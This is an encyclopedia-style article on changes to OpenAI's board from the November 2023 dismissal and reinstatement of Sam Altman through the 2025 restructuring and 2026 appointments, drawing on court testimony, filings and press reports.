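# Changes in OpenAI's board membership, November 2023 to December 2025

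## What did OpenAI's board control, and who replaced it in November 2023?

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded it as a charity in December 2015, and the charity's board still controlled the business after ChatGPT made it one of the most valuable private companies in the world. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving. Their successors enlarged the board over the following two years, and in October 2025 OpenAI restructured, adding a second board for a new for-profit company under the charity's control.

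### The powers of a charity's board

By 2023 the OpenAI nonprofit, a charity, did hardly any of the work itself. Its founders had worried since 2017 that donations would never pay for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary whose investors could earn a return up to a fixed cap. All the employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property then moved to the subsidiary, according to *Musk v. Altman* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's order in Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn to profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and $2 billion in 2021, and in January 2023 it agreed to invest another $10 billion.

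The nonprofit's directors had full management control of the subsidiary. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring plans, stressed this point to the state officials who supervise charities. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, and they chose their own colleagues and successors without a vote by investors or staff. The bylaws let a majority of directors remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

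The directors' duty was to the mission of making AGI benefit humanity. Musk's lawyers hired David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert witness for the 2026 trial. According to Piedmont Exedra, he testified that a nonprofit has no owners, that its directors owe loyalty to its purpose, and that choosing and judging the chief executive is among their most important jobs. OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* described the arrangement similarly, but objected that it kept the board from directly considering the interests of those who would finance the work.

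Investors had some contractual protection. Under a 2019 agreement that GeekWire found among the court filings, limited partners had to approve "Major Decisions" such as a merger, a dissolution or a change of structure. They voted in proportion to the money they had invested, and Microsoft's 85% share effectively gave it a veto. But Microsoft had no seat on the board, and the directors did not consult it before they dismissed Altman.

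### The six directors

The board had nine directors at the start of 2023, according to *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which Loeber compiled from tax filings and archived web pages. The investor Reid Hoffman stepped down in January, citing possible conflicts with his investments. Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist with close ties to Musk, left in March, and the former congressman Will Hurd left in July to run for president. Nobody replaced them, which left six directors, so four votes were enough for a majority. The same four directors would have been one vote short on a board of nine.

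| Director | Position in November 2023 | On the board since | What became of the seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | 2015 | Lost it on 17 November 2023; rejoined in March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chair of the board | 2017 or earlier | Lost it on 17 November 2023; returned as president but not as a director |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | 2017 or earlier | Left the board in the November settlement |
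| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | April 2018 | Kept it |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | November 2018 | Resigned in the November settlement |
| Helen Toner | Strategy director at a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology | September 2021 | Resigned in the November settlement |

D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were the independent directors, meaning that they did not work for OpenAI and supposedly had no interest that could compromise their judgement. Loeber doubted that they were free of such interests. D'Angelo was building Poe, a chat service that used OpenAI's models and competed with its products. McCauley and Toner both sat on the six-person advisory board of an AI governance institute, and Loeber thought this overlap made their votes too predictable. He did not accuse any of the three of acting on a conflict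 of interest.

### The dismissal and the return

Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner cast the four votes to dismiss Altman. Sutskever had sent the other three a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he testified that he thought dismissal was the right response. Publicly, the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board also removed Brockman as a director, and he quit the company within hours. Microsoft offered to hire both men and their colleagues. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The threat was credible because Microsoft was prepared to match their pay and unvested shares, which GeekWire estimated would cost about $25 billion. The two sides settled on 21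 November.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman as chief executive but could not prevent his return. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued to California's attorney general that a board replaced for doing its core job appeared subordinate to the business it was meant to control. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, attributed Altman's return to Microsoft and to a workforce that OpenAI could not replace. Investors could apply pressure and offer jobs, but it was the staff who threatened to leave, which would have emptied the company.

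### How the two sides settled on Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo

The settlement created a three-member board, called the interim board here and the "initial board" by OpenAI. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined, and D'Angelo kept his seat.

Altman had wanted every director who had backed his removal to go. According to Lopatto's (2026) live coverage, he testified in 2026 that he was still very angry during the talks and expected to be cleaning up a mess he had not made, but was willing to return under other conditions. In exchange for their seats, the outgoing directors got an inquiry into the events and a board that included neither Altman nor Brockman. Keeping both men off the board at first made sense because the new directors were about to examine Altman's conduct and Brockman's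 removal.

Why D'Angelo stayed on the board is harder to document. Press accounts at the time described him as the old board's representative on the new one. That fits the message that Altman, restored as chief executive, sent to staff on 29 November. He thanked D'Angelo together with McCauley and Toner for working with his side on a solution, but didn't say why D'Angelo was kept.

Much more is known about the conversation on Altman's side, because a text thread from 21 November became an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*. In it, Altman discussed possible directors with Microsoft's Satya Nadella (chief executive), Kevin Scott (chief technology officer) and Brad Smith (president). The court first released the thread with the candidates' names blacked out. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* reported most of the names after Nadella testified in May 2026.

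Microsoft executives objected to two candidates. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. He suggested Bing Gordon, a games executive and investor, but Nadella pointed out that Gordon had long sat on Amazon's board. Nadella confirmed in court that he opposed both because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI, GeekWire reported. Scott called Belinda Johnson, formerly of Airbnb, "great". Smith recommended Anne Sweeney, a former Disney television executive, and Leslie Kilgore, a former marketing chief at Netflix. Nadella proposed Ursula Burns, who had led Xerox, and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation.

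None of these people joined the interim board. Altman had earlier expected a five-person board that included Summers and had other seats open. By evening he was proposing a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with Taylor in charge of the investigation and himself as chief executive without a board seat. Smith called Summers "so mercurial" and disliked the idea of him deciding Altman's future. Altman wrote that he would accept the choice given his conversations with Summers, but he also complained about it bluntly and asked whether Microsoft could accept it. Nadella asked for Summers's phone number.

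Musk's lawyers presented the thread as evidence that Microsoft steered a charity's board on which it had no formal role, and GeekWire described its influence as close to a "shadow veto". Nadella answered that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board was free to ignore them. The messages partly support both accounts. Altman sought Microsoft's consent before he settled, and Microsoft judged at least two candidates by its own commercial interests. But Summers joined the board despite an objection from Microsoft's president, and the thread does not show how the outgoing directors, who still held the votes, reached their decision. The filings were also exhibits chosen to support Musk's case. Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, became a director in March 2024, but it is not established that she owed her election to him.

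Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella testified that he wanted directors with enough "maturity" to keep OpenAI from collapsing. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people he had suggested for the new board had a safety background, Nadella replied that he had not thought safety was the problem. At the same hearing, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, he said the old board should have contacted him before it acted because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor.

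The court never ruled on whether any of this was improper. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that an advisory jury found after two hours that Musk had sued too late, and that Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict on 18 May 2026.

### The interim board's work and the WilmerHale review

Taylor told staff in a message on 29 November that the interim board would recruit a larger board with experience ranging "from technology to safety to policy", improve OpenAI's governance, and form a committee to oversee an independent review of the crisis. On 8 December, OpenAI announced that the committee consisted of Taylor and Summers, who had interviewed several law firms and chosen two lawyers from WilmerHale for the review. D'Angelo, who had taken part in the decision under review, was not on the committee.

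WilmerHale's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board, its advisers and OpenAI's executives. The committee published a summary of their findings in March 2024, when OpenAI announced that Altman and three new directors were joining the board. According to the summary, the old board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The directors had believed that removing him would ease internal management problems, and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. They had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

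According to the summary, the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", and its public statement of 17 November had accurately described its decision and reasons, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible, since a board may be free to dismiss someone without being obliged to, but they leave open whether Altman had misled the directors. The committee recommended that the full board endorse his rehiring, and the board declared full confidence in him and Brockman.

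Critics usually object that outsiders could not check the review. OpenAI published only the committee's summary, a few paragraphs that quote none of the documents. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that there had been no written report, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that the directors who joined later had heard the details in oral briefings, but a person involved disputed his account.

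Sworn testimony has since filled part of the gap, and it supports the summary on procedure. Sutskever said in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". He also admitted that he had passed on serious allegations from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, without checking them with the people concerned. McCauley's deposition also describes a loss of trust, but in more detail. Piedmont Exedra reported her account of lies, resistance to oversight, repeated crises and complaints from senior managers, at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise. Her account suggests that the summary separated trust from safety too sharply, because a board that cannot rely on its chief executive's reports cannot supervise safety, even if no particular product worries it.

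Along with the summary, the board announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and additional committees, including one devoted to OpenAI's mission. The addition of four directors ended the interim period.

### Microsoft's observer seat

In the messages of 29 November 2023, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board, who could attend meetings and see board information. Nadella has said that Microsoft did not want a full seat, although some press reports during the crisis had said it was seeking one.

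Microsoft held its nonvoting observer seat for about seven months. By the end of that period, competition authorities in Britain, the European Union and the United States were looking into its partnership with OpenAI, and the seat had some bearing on how much influence Microsoft had, even without a vote. The seat also let Microsoft, which sold rival AI products, observe OpenAI's internal deliberations. In early July 2024, press reports said that Apple, which had just agreed to build ChatGPT into its devices, would also receive an observer role, to be filled by its executive Phil Schiller. Days later, Microsoft gave up its seat with immediate effect. It said that the new board had made significant progress and that an observer was no longer necessary, while much of the press coverage linked the decision to the regulators' inquiries. Apple did not take up the reported role, and OpenAI said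 it would hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors instead.

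## Who joined and who left between March 2024 and the end of 2025?

OpenAI's board grew from three voting directors to ten between March 2024 and January 2025, then shrank to eight by the end of 2025.

| Date | Change | Voting directors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo form the interim board | 3 |
| 8 March 2024 | Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo join; Sam Altman returns | 7 |
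| 13 June 2024 | Paul Nakasone joins | 8 |
| 8 August 2024 | Zico Kolter joins | 9 |
| 14 January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi joins | 10 |
| After 7 May 2025, exact date unknown | Simo leaves | 9 |
| 19 November 2025 | Summers resigns | 8 |

Some reports gave the wrong total for March 2024. Semafor's *Sam Altman reinstated to OpenAI board* (2024) put the board at eight people, but OpenAI's announcement of 8 March named seven members. Semafor may have counted Microsoft's non-voting observer as the eighth, but it did not say whom it had included.

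### March 2024: three outside directors and Altman

Desmond-Hellmann, a cancer doctor, had been president of product development at the biotechnology company Genentech, where she helped lead work on the first gene-targeted cancer drugs. She was chancellor of the University of California, San Francisco, from 2009 to 2014 and then ran the Gates Foundation until 2020. According to Inside Philanthropy, her interest at the foundation was "precision public health", or using data and technology to improve the health of people whom markets neglect. She was a director of Pfizer when she joined OpenAI's board and had earlier been a director of Meta, Facebook's parent company.

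Seligman is a lawyer who clerked for Justice Thurgood Marshall at the US Supreme Court and became a partner at the Washington firm Williams & Connolly, where her clients included Bill and Hillary Clinton. At Sony she became general counsel, responsible for legal and compliance matters worldwide, and was also president of Sony's American parent company and of its entertainment business. In March 2024 she sat on the boards of three listed companies, including the film and television group Paramount Global.

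Simo had run the Facebook app, including its news feed, video, marketplace and advertising, before she became chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. She was also a director of the online shopping company Shopify and had founded a clinic and research foundation for disorders of the nervous and immune systems.

OpenAI said it chose the three for their experience of leading global organisations and dealing with complex regulation, and for their backgrounds in technology, nonprofits and board governance. Taylor added that they would help the board oversee the company's growth and keep it to its mission. Their regulatory experience was immediately useful because competition authorities were looking into the partnership with Microsoft and Elon Musk had sued OpenAI the week before. OpenAI did not say that any of the three had a background in AI safety, although Taylor had promised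 in November to recruit directors with safety experience. Taylor told reporters the board would keep expanding and look for people with other perspectives, according to Axios' *Sam Altman returns to OpenAI's board* (2024).

Altman returned to the board the same day, after the WilmerHale review ended. On a call with reporters, he said he was pleased "this whole thing is over" and that he had learned from how he had handled his lack of trust in a former director. He didn't name the person, but Semafor pointed out that he had fallen out with Helen Toner. Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had resigned in November, published a statement. They wrote that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable". They urged the new board to hold to the mission and wished it well.

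### June to August 2024: a general and a machine learning professor

The next two appointments followed a public dispute about safety. In mid-May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, resigned. The team worked on keeping future AI systems under human control even if they became much more capable than people. Leike complained publicly that safety had come second to products, and OpenAI broke up the team. The board formed a Safety and Security Committee before the end of the month.

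Nakasone, a retired US Army general, became a director on 13 June. He had a central role in creating US Cyber Command, the military's organisation for operations in computer networks, and was its longest-serving leader. He also ran the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems. Earlier, he had served with cyber units in the United States, South Korea, Iraq and Afghanistan.

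In its announcement of 13 June 2024, OpenAI said it wanted Nakasone to help protect the supercomputers on which it trains models, its customers' data, and its model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without OpenAI's permission or safeguards. OpenAI also hoped he would help it use AI to defend hospitals, schools and banks against cyberattacks. His first task was to join the new committee.

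OpenAI did not mention the May resignations, so only their timing suggests a link to Nakasone's appointment. His expertise also addressed only part of the complaint. He knew how to protect computer systems from hostile governments and criminals, whereas Leike's team had studied how to stop an AI system from acting against its developers' wishes.

Kolter, who joined on 8 August, had worked much more directly on that problem. He headed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, where he had worked for 12 years after a doctorate at Stanford and a fellowship at MIT. Much of his research concerned robustness, meaning whether a model still gives the right answer when someone alters its input to mislead it. He developed some of the first methods for training deep learning models whose answers provably stay the same when the input is altered by up to a certain amount. In 2023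 his team showed that a program could find text that makes a language model ignore its safeguards.

In its announcement of 8 August 2024, OpenAI said that Kolter would strengthen its governance "with expertise in AI safety and alignment", and called him an invaluable technical director. He was the first AI researcher on the board since Sutskever left it. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee. At the time, he was chief expert at the engineering company Bosch and chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety and security start-up.

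OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which Altman signed in November 2025, confirms that the nonprofit had nine voting directors at the end of 2024. It classifies eight of them as independent, presumably everyone but Altman.

The return also lists the directors' pay for 2024. Taylor, D'Angelo and Desmond-Hellmann each received $140,000, and Summers $143,702. Seligman and Simo received $127,500 each, Nakasone $99,030 and Kolter $53,494, roughly in line with their later joining dates. According to the return, the directors worked an estimated five hours a week on average. All of the money came from related organisations, a category that includes the companies the charity controls, and none from the charity itself.

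### January 2025: an infrastructure investor

Ogunlesi joined the board on 14 January 2025, when OpenAI needed far more computing power than it had and far more money to pay for it. He had spent most of his career financing large projects. Like Seligman, he clerked for Justice Marshall, and he then practised law at Cravath, Swaine & Moore in New York. He next spent 23 years at the bank Credit Suisse, where he led the investment banking division worldwide from 2002 to 2004. In 2006 he founded Global Infrastructure Partners, one of the largest investors in infrastructure, which he still ran when OpenAI appointed him. He was also a senior managing director and board member of the asset manager BlackRock, and had been lead director at Goldman Sachs.

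When OpenAI announced Ogunlesi's appointment to the board on 14 January 2025, it cited his knowledge of corporate finance, infrastructure investment and global markets, and said his advice would be invaluable during "the global transformation of AI infrastructure". It presented him as an addition to a board that already had expertise in technology, AI safety, cybersecurity, regulation, economics, nonprofits and governance. Ogunlesi said that strategy and investment in infrastructure would be key to unlocking AI's potential.

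One week later, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to build data centres in the United States. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI hires InstaCart CEO Fidji Simo for major leadership role*, described it as a joint venture with the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX. The partners planned to spend $500 billion by 2029. OpenAI had not mentioned Stargate when it appointed Ogunlesi, and nothing shows that it recruited him to work on the project. Still, OpenAI was about to commit to spending on this scale, so it had a plain reason to want a director who had spent two decades financing infrastructure such as power stations and ports.

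### Simo moves into management

On 7 May 2025 Altman told staff that Simo would become "CEO of Applications" and report to him. He had planned to announce it a few weeks later, but the news leaked. Her division would combine the existing teams that turned OpenAI's research into products and ran its business operations. Altman remained chief executive of OpenAI as a whole and said he would focus more on research, computing power and safety systems.

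In his message, which OpenAI reproduced in its announcement of 7 May 2025, Altman gave the company's growth as the reason. He wrote that OpenAI had begun as a research laboratory and had since become a product company with hundreds of millions of users and an infrastructure company, and that each of these could be a large company of its own. Kahn noted that Simo had commercial experience, having taken Instacart public in 2023 and expanded its advertising revenue. Kahn also cited a report in the technology publication The Information, whose unnamed sources said that Altman did not want to keep running all of OpenAI for much longer.

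Simo's new job was hard to combine with a seat on the board. As a director she had a vote on whether Altman stayed chief executive, but as head of Applications she would depend on him for her own position. She would also stop being an independent director once she became an employee. Altman praised her contribution to the board over the previous year but did not say when she would give up the seat. She was to hand over her role at Instacart during the following months and start at OpenAI later in the year. *Fidji Simo's medical leave from OpenAI* (Hinchliffe, 2026) dates her arrival to the middle of 2025.

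OpenAI does not appear to have announced when Simo left the board. She was still a director on 7 May 2025 but was not among the eight directors named in June 2026 on *Our structure*, a page on OpenAI's website, so she left between those dates. An organisation chart published by The Information lists the same eight names but is undated.

Simo very probably left much earlier. The structure page sets out the arrangements that OpenAI announced with its restructuring on 28 October 2025, and it describes a board of independent directors and Altman. Simo had been an employee for some months by then, so she did not fit that description. But the page's list of names also omits Summers, so OpenAI must have revised it after October, and it cannot prove who was on the board on the day of the restructuring. The count of nine directors before Summers resigned, and eight after, depends on Simo having already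 left.

Simo gave up her full-time post in July 2026 for health reasons and became a part-time adviser, according to Hinchliffe's *Fidji Simo steps back from OpenAI* (2026).

### Summers resigns

Summers's departure is much easier to date. In the second week of November 2025, the US House Oversight Committee released a large set of documents from the estate of Jeffrey Epstein, including his emails with Summers. Epstein, a financier, had pleaded guilty in 2008 to soliciting prostitution from a minor and died in 2019 while facing federal sex trafficking charges. In one email exchange, he and Summers discussed public attitudes toward allegations of sexual harassment (Metz, 2025, *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*).

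The press had already reported that Summers knew Epstein, particularly while Summers was president of Harvard University from 2001 to 2006, when Harvard was accepting gifts from Epstein. Now the correspondence itself embarrassed Summers, as did the fact that he had kept it up. According to Hutchinson (2025), in *Larry Summers resigns from OpenAI board in wake of Epstein email revelations*, no survivor has accused Summers of wrongdoing, and no public evidence suggests that he took part in Epstein's crimes.

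On Monday 17 November Summers said that he was "deeply ashamed" and took full responsibility for his "misguided decision to continue communicating with Mr. Epstein". He said he would keep teaching at Harvard but step back from public commitments to help rebuild trust. His seat on OpenAI's board could well count as a public commitment, but he had not said whether he would give it up.

Summers's resignation from OpenAI's board was announced on Wednesday 19 November, as Bloomberg Law's *Larry Summers Steps Down From OpenAI Board Over Epstein Ties* (2025) reported that day. Summers said that he had decided to resign "in line with" his earlier announcement, and that he was grateful to have served and excited about the company's potential. The board said that it respected his decision and appreciated his contributions and perspective. Neither Summers nor the board mentioned Epstein in their statements.

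Both sides therefore described the resignation as Summers's own choice. Neither Hutchinson nor Metz reported that the board, Altman or an investor had asked him to go, and there is no evidence either way about whether anyone at OpenAI pressed him. His colleagues had the power to remove him, and the two-day delay and the attention to the emails might suggest pressure. But the delay may also reflect how many positions he had to give up that week. The New York Times reported that he would leave the chair of the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, as well as roles at the Center for American Progress and Yale's Budget Lab. He also stopped appearing as a paid contributor on Bloomberg's television channel. Some of these organizations may have wanted him to leave. The New York Times itself said that it would not renew his contract as an opinion writer.

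OpenAI had chosen him, according to Metz, for his deep connections on Wall Street and in Washington. His resignation left Taylor as the only remaining director who had overseen the WilmerHale review.

### The directors on 31 December 2025

Assuming Simo had left, the board had eight voting directors at the end of 2025: Taylor (still chair), Altman, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Kolter, Nakasone, Ogunlesi and Seligman. Only Altman and D'Angelo had been directors before the crisis of November 2023.

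## How did the safety committee and the 2025 restructuring divide the directors' roles?

The eight directors who remained at the end of 2025 all governed the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit had been called since October, but only seven also governed OpenAI Group PBC, the new company that ran the business. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company legally bound to pursue a stated public purpose as well as its stockholders' interests. Some directors also sat on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which could stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

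### How the safety committee gained its powers

When OpenAI (2024) announced the SSC on 28 May 2024, it had just begun training its next leading model. The chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security joined the four directors on the committee. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and send recommendations to the full board, but it could only advise. As one of the four directors, Altman was helping to review the practices of the company he ran.

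| Date | Directors on the SSC | Stated powers |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman, Sam Altman | Recommend measures to the full board |
| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone joins | Unchanged |
| 8 August 2024 | Zico Kolter joins | Unchanged |
| 16 September 2024 | Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman | Oversee model launches and delay a release, "along with the full board" |
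| 28 October 2025 | Kolter (chair) and, presumably, the same three colleagues | Require safety measures, up to halting a release |
| 9 September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins | Unchanged |

Altman and Taylor left the committee in September 2024, when the 90-day review ended, and OpenAI no longer listed any employees as members. Fortune (2024) led its report with Altman's departure. *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) called the SSC an independent oversight committee but did not mention his departure. Managers would now brief the committee on the safety tests of each major model, and the committee would approve the framework for deciding when a model was ready to launch.

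It was less clear whether the SSC could delay a release on its own. The phrase "along with the full board" did not specify what would happen if the committee's four members wanted a delay and the other five directors did not. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the SSC had the authority to delay releases and left out the phrase. The board had defined the committee's powers in a resolution dated 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published.

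The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) before the restructuring states more explicitly that the SSC "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The memorandum also required a contract giving the SSC an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security, because the PBC would now build and release the models.

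According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that the SSC had formally asked for a delay twice. He said that its requests for more information had also delayed other models, and that nobody had resisted. The committee has therefore used its power, but outsiders don't know which models it delayed or for how long, so they cannot tell whether any delay hurt OpenAI much.

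The committee may also lack the capacity for its work. Tyler Whitmer, one of the campaign's lawyers, discussed the settlement in *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode. The episode's summary describes the SSC as four part-time volunteers without permanent staff. All four received directors' pay, so they were not volunteers, but directors averaged five hours a week in 2024, which is very little time for checking the safety of several major models a year.

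### Two boards with nearly the same members

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a cleaner separation, in which a PBC would run the business and the nonprofit would do charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, were reviewing the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. On 28 October, Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the recapitalization was complete and said that OpenAI had made several changes because of its talks with the two offices.

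The Foundation received 26% of the PBC's shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation controls the PBC's board through a special class of stock, Class N, which carries the right to appoint directors. A 26% stake would not normally let its owner choose the whole board. Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% and still choose the board.

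The Foundation put all its own directors on the PBC's board except Kolter, who became a non-voting observer. He may attend every meeting of that board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly receive, plus any other information they get on safety and security.

*The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, reproduced OpenAI's list of Foundation directors on the day of the restructuring. The list had nine names, including Larry Summers but not Fidji Simo. This confirms that Simo had left the board by then, so the Foundation began with nine directors and the PBC with eight.

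### The attorneys general's terms

Both attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for commitments, several of which concern the directors. Neither approved the restructuring as such.

The most important one allows OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. A PBC's directors normally balance its public purpose against its stockholders' financial interests. Under this rule, if delaying a model for more testing would lose the PBC a large contract, its directors must leave the lost money out of their decision. The rule covers the PBC's whole board as well as the SSC, and OpenAI had to write it into the PBC's certificate of incorporation.

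On issues other than safety and security, directors balance interests in the ordinary way. Not For Private Gain, in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), welcomed the safety and security rule but regretted that it did not explicitly cover other decisions in which profit and mission could conflict, such as lobbying. OpenAI has not publicly explained which issues it thinks fall outside safety and security.

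The terms also require the SSC to remain a committee of the Foundation and bar its chair from being a director of the PBC. Within one year, the Foundation must have at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, who do not sit on the PBC's board. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training in their duties to each, taught by the PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent. Members of the Foundation's mission committee must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year.

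### Can anyone else remove a PBC director?

Published accounts differ on who could appoint and remove the PBC's directors. Obsolete reported that only the Foundation could, and JD Supra's legal summary, *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, likewise called the Foundation's authority over both "exclusive".

California's memorandum gives the Foundation the "sole power and authority" to appoint directors, but only "the power and authority" to remove them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) makes the same distinction. OpenAI's statement that the Foundation can replace directors at any time is accurate but does not rule out removal by someone else.

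The Foundation can remove the PBC's directors, but Not For Private Gain found that the company's certificate of incorporation also lets stockholders do so by a two-thirds vote. Stockholders may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

In practice, the stockholders' power is hard to use. If votes match the stakes OpenAI gave for October 2025, stockholders opposed by the Foundation would need about 90% of the remaining votes. They would need Microsoft's support, because the other stockholders together hold only 47% of the company. On a board of eight, they could remove two directors in a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. Still, as Not For Private Gain argued, investors could use this power against a director they thought too devoted to the mission, and a director may bear that in mind.

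The restructuring may also have made it harder to dismiss Altman. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a short report on an e-commerce news site, described an analysis that Schizer prepared for the Musk trial. According to that report, dismissing the chief executive now requires two thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors, where it once required a simple majority of the nonprofit's board. The PBC had seven such directors in October 2025, so dismissal would have needed five votes. The Foundation could presumably get round the rule by replacing PBC directors who refused to act, but its board consists mostly of the same people.

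### Can directors supervise themselves?

The main objection to the two-board structure is that the boards are nearly identical. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the Not For Private Gain campaign, told Obsolete that this overlap significantly undermined the Foundation's power to appoint and dismiss PBC directors. To dismiss any of them, the Foundation's directors would have to remove themselves or close colleagues.

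In the campaign's November 2025 statement, Hedley and the other signatories doubted that even conscientious directors could consistently keep track of which board they were acting for and to whom they owed loyalty. If most directors came to put the PBC first, they argued, the Foundation's control would be "effectively meaningless" as a protection for the mission. It would mainly strengthen the directors against large stockholders such as Microsoft.

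Robert Weissman of Public Citizen went further, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 was arguably an attempt to do so, but it lasted five days. Kolter's later testimony about delayed releases is better evidence against Weissman's claim, at least on safety.

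OpenAI replies that shared directors "avoid fragmented governance" and help the mission and commercial success advance together. This argument has some merit, because a separate Foundation board would depend on the PBC for its information, and the two boards could give managers conflicting instructions. Todor Markov, another former employee, offered a different partial answer in Obsolete, saying that the Foundation's directors have a legal duty to the mission, so the attorneys general can act against them if they neglect it.

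However, OpenAI's answer addresses coordination rather than Hedley's objection about supervision. Companies often put the same people on the boards of a parent and its subsidiary, which causes little trouble when the parent is the sole owner. Here other investors own about three quarters of the PBC, and their interests can differ from the Foundation's. Markov's safeguard also depends on the attorneys general finding out about a breach, but the directors deliberate in private.

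The conflict should be smallest on safety, because the directors must put the mission first on both boards. Even on safety, a director who worries about the PBC's finances in one meeting may struggle to ignore them in the next. The conflict is greater when the directors choose a chief executive or decide how OpenAI lobbies. At the end of 2025, Kolter was the only director who owed no duty to the PBC's investors, and he had no vote on its board.

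Having more directors like Kolter would not remove every financial motive, because the Foundation will receive extra shares if the PBC's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain feared that the prospect of these shares would tempt the Foundation, and the SSC with it, to favour speed over caution.

### The 2026 appointments and the two-director deadline

In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced the first new directors since the restructuring: David Vélez, founder and chief executive of the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the American financial company BNY. Both would join the PBC's board as well as the Foundation's, increasing the overlap between the two boards. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) linked their arrival to a possible stock market listing in 2027. The Foundation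 now had ten directors, and Kolter was still the only one without a seat on the PBC's board.

Paul Christiano became the second on 9 September. From 2017 to 2021 he had led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and he later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he would now stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of models. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join its board and the SSC and be a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both boards, which contradicts the announcement.

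In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 15% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within three years. He thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable, and said his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

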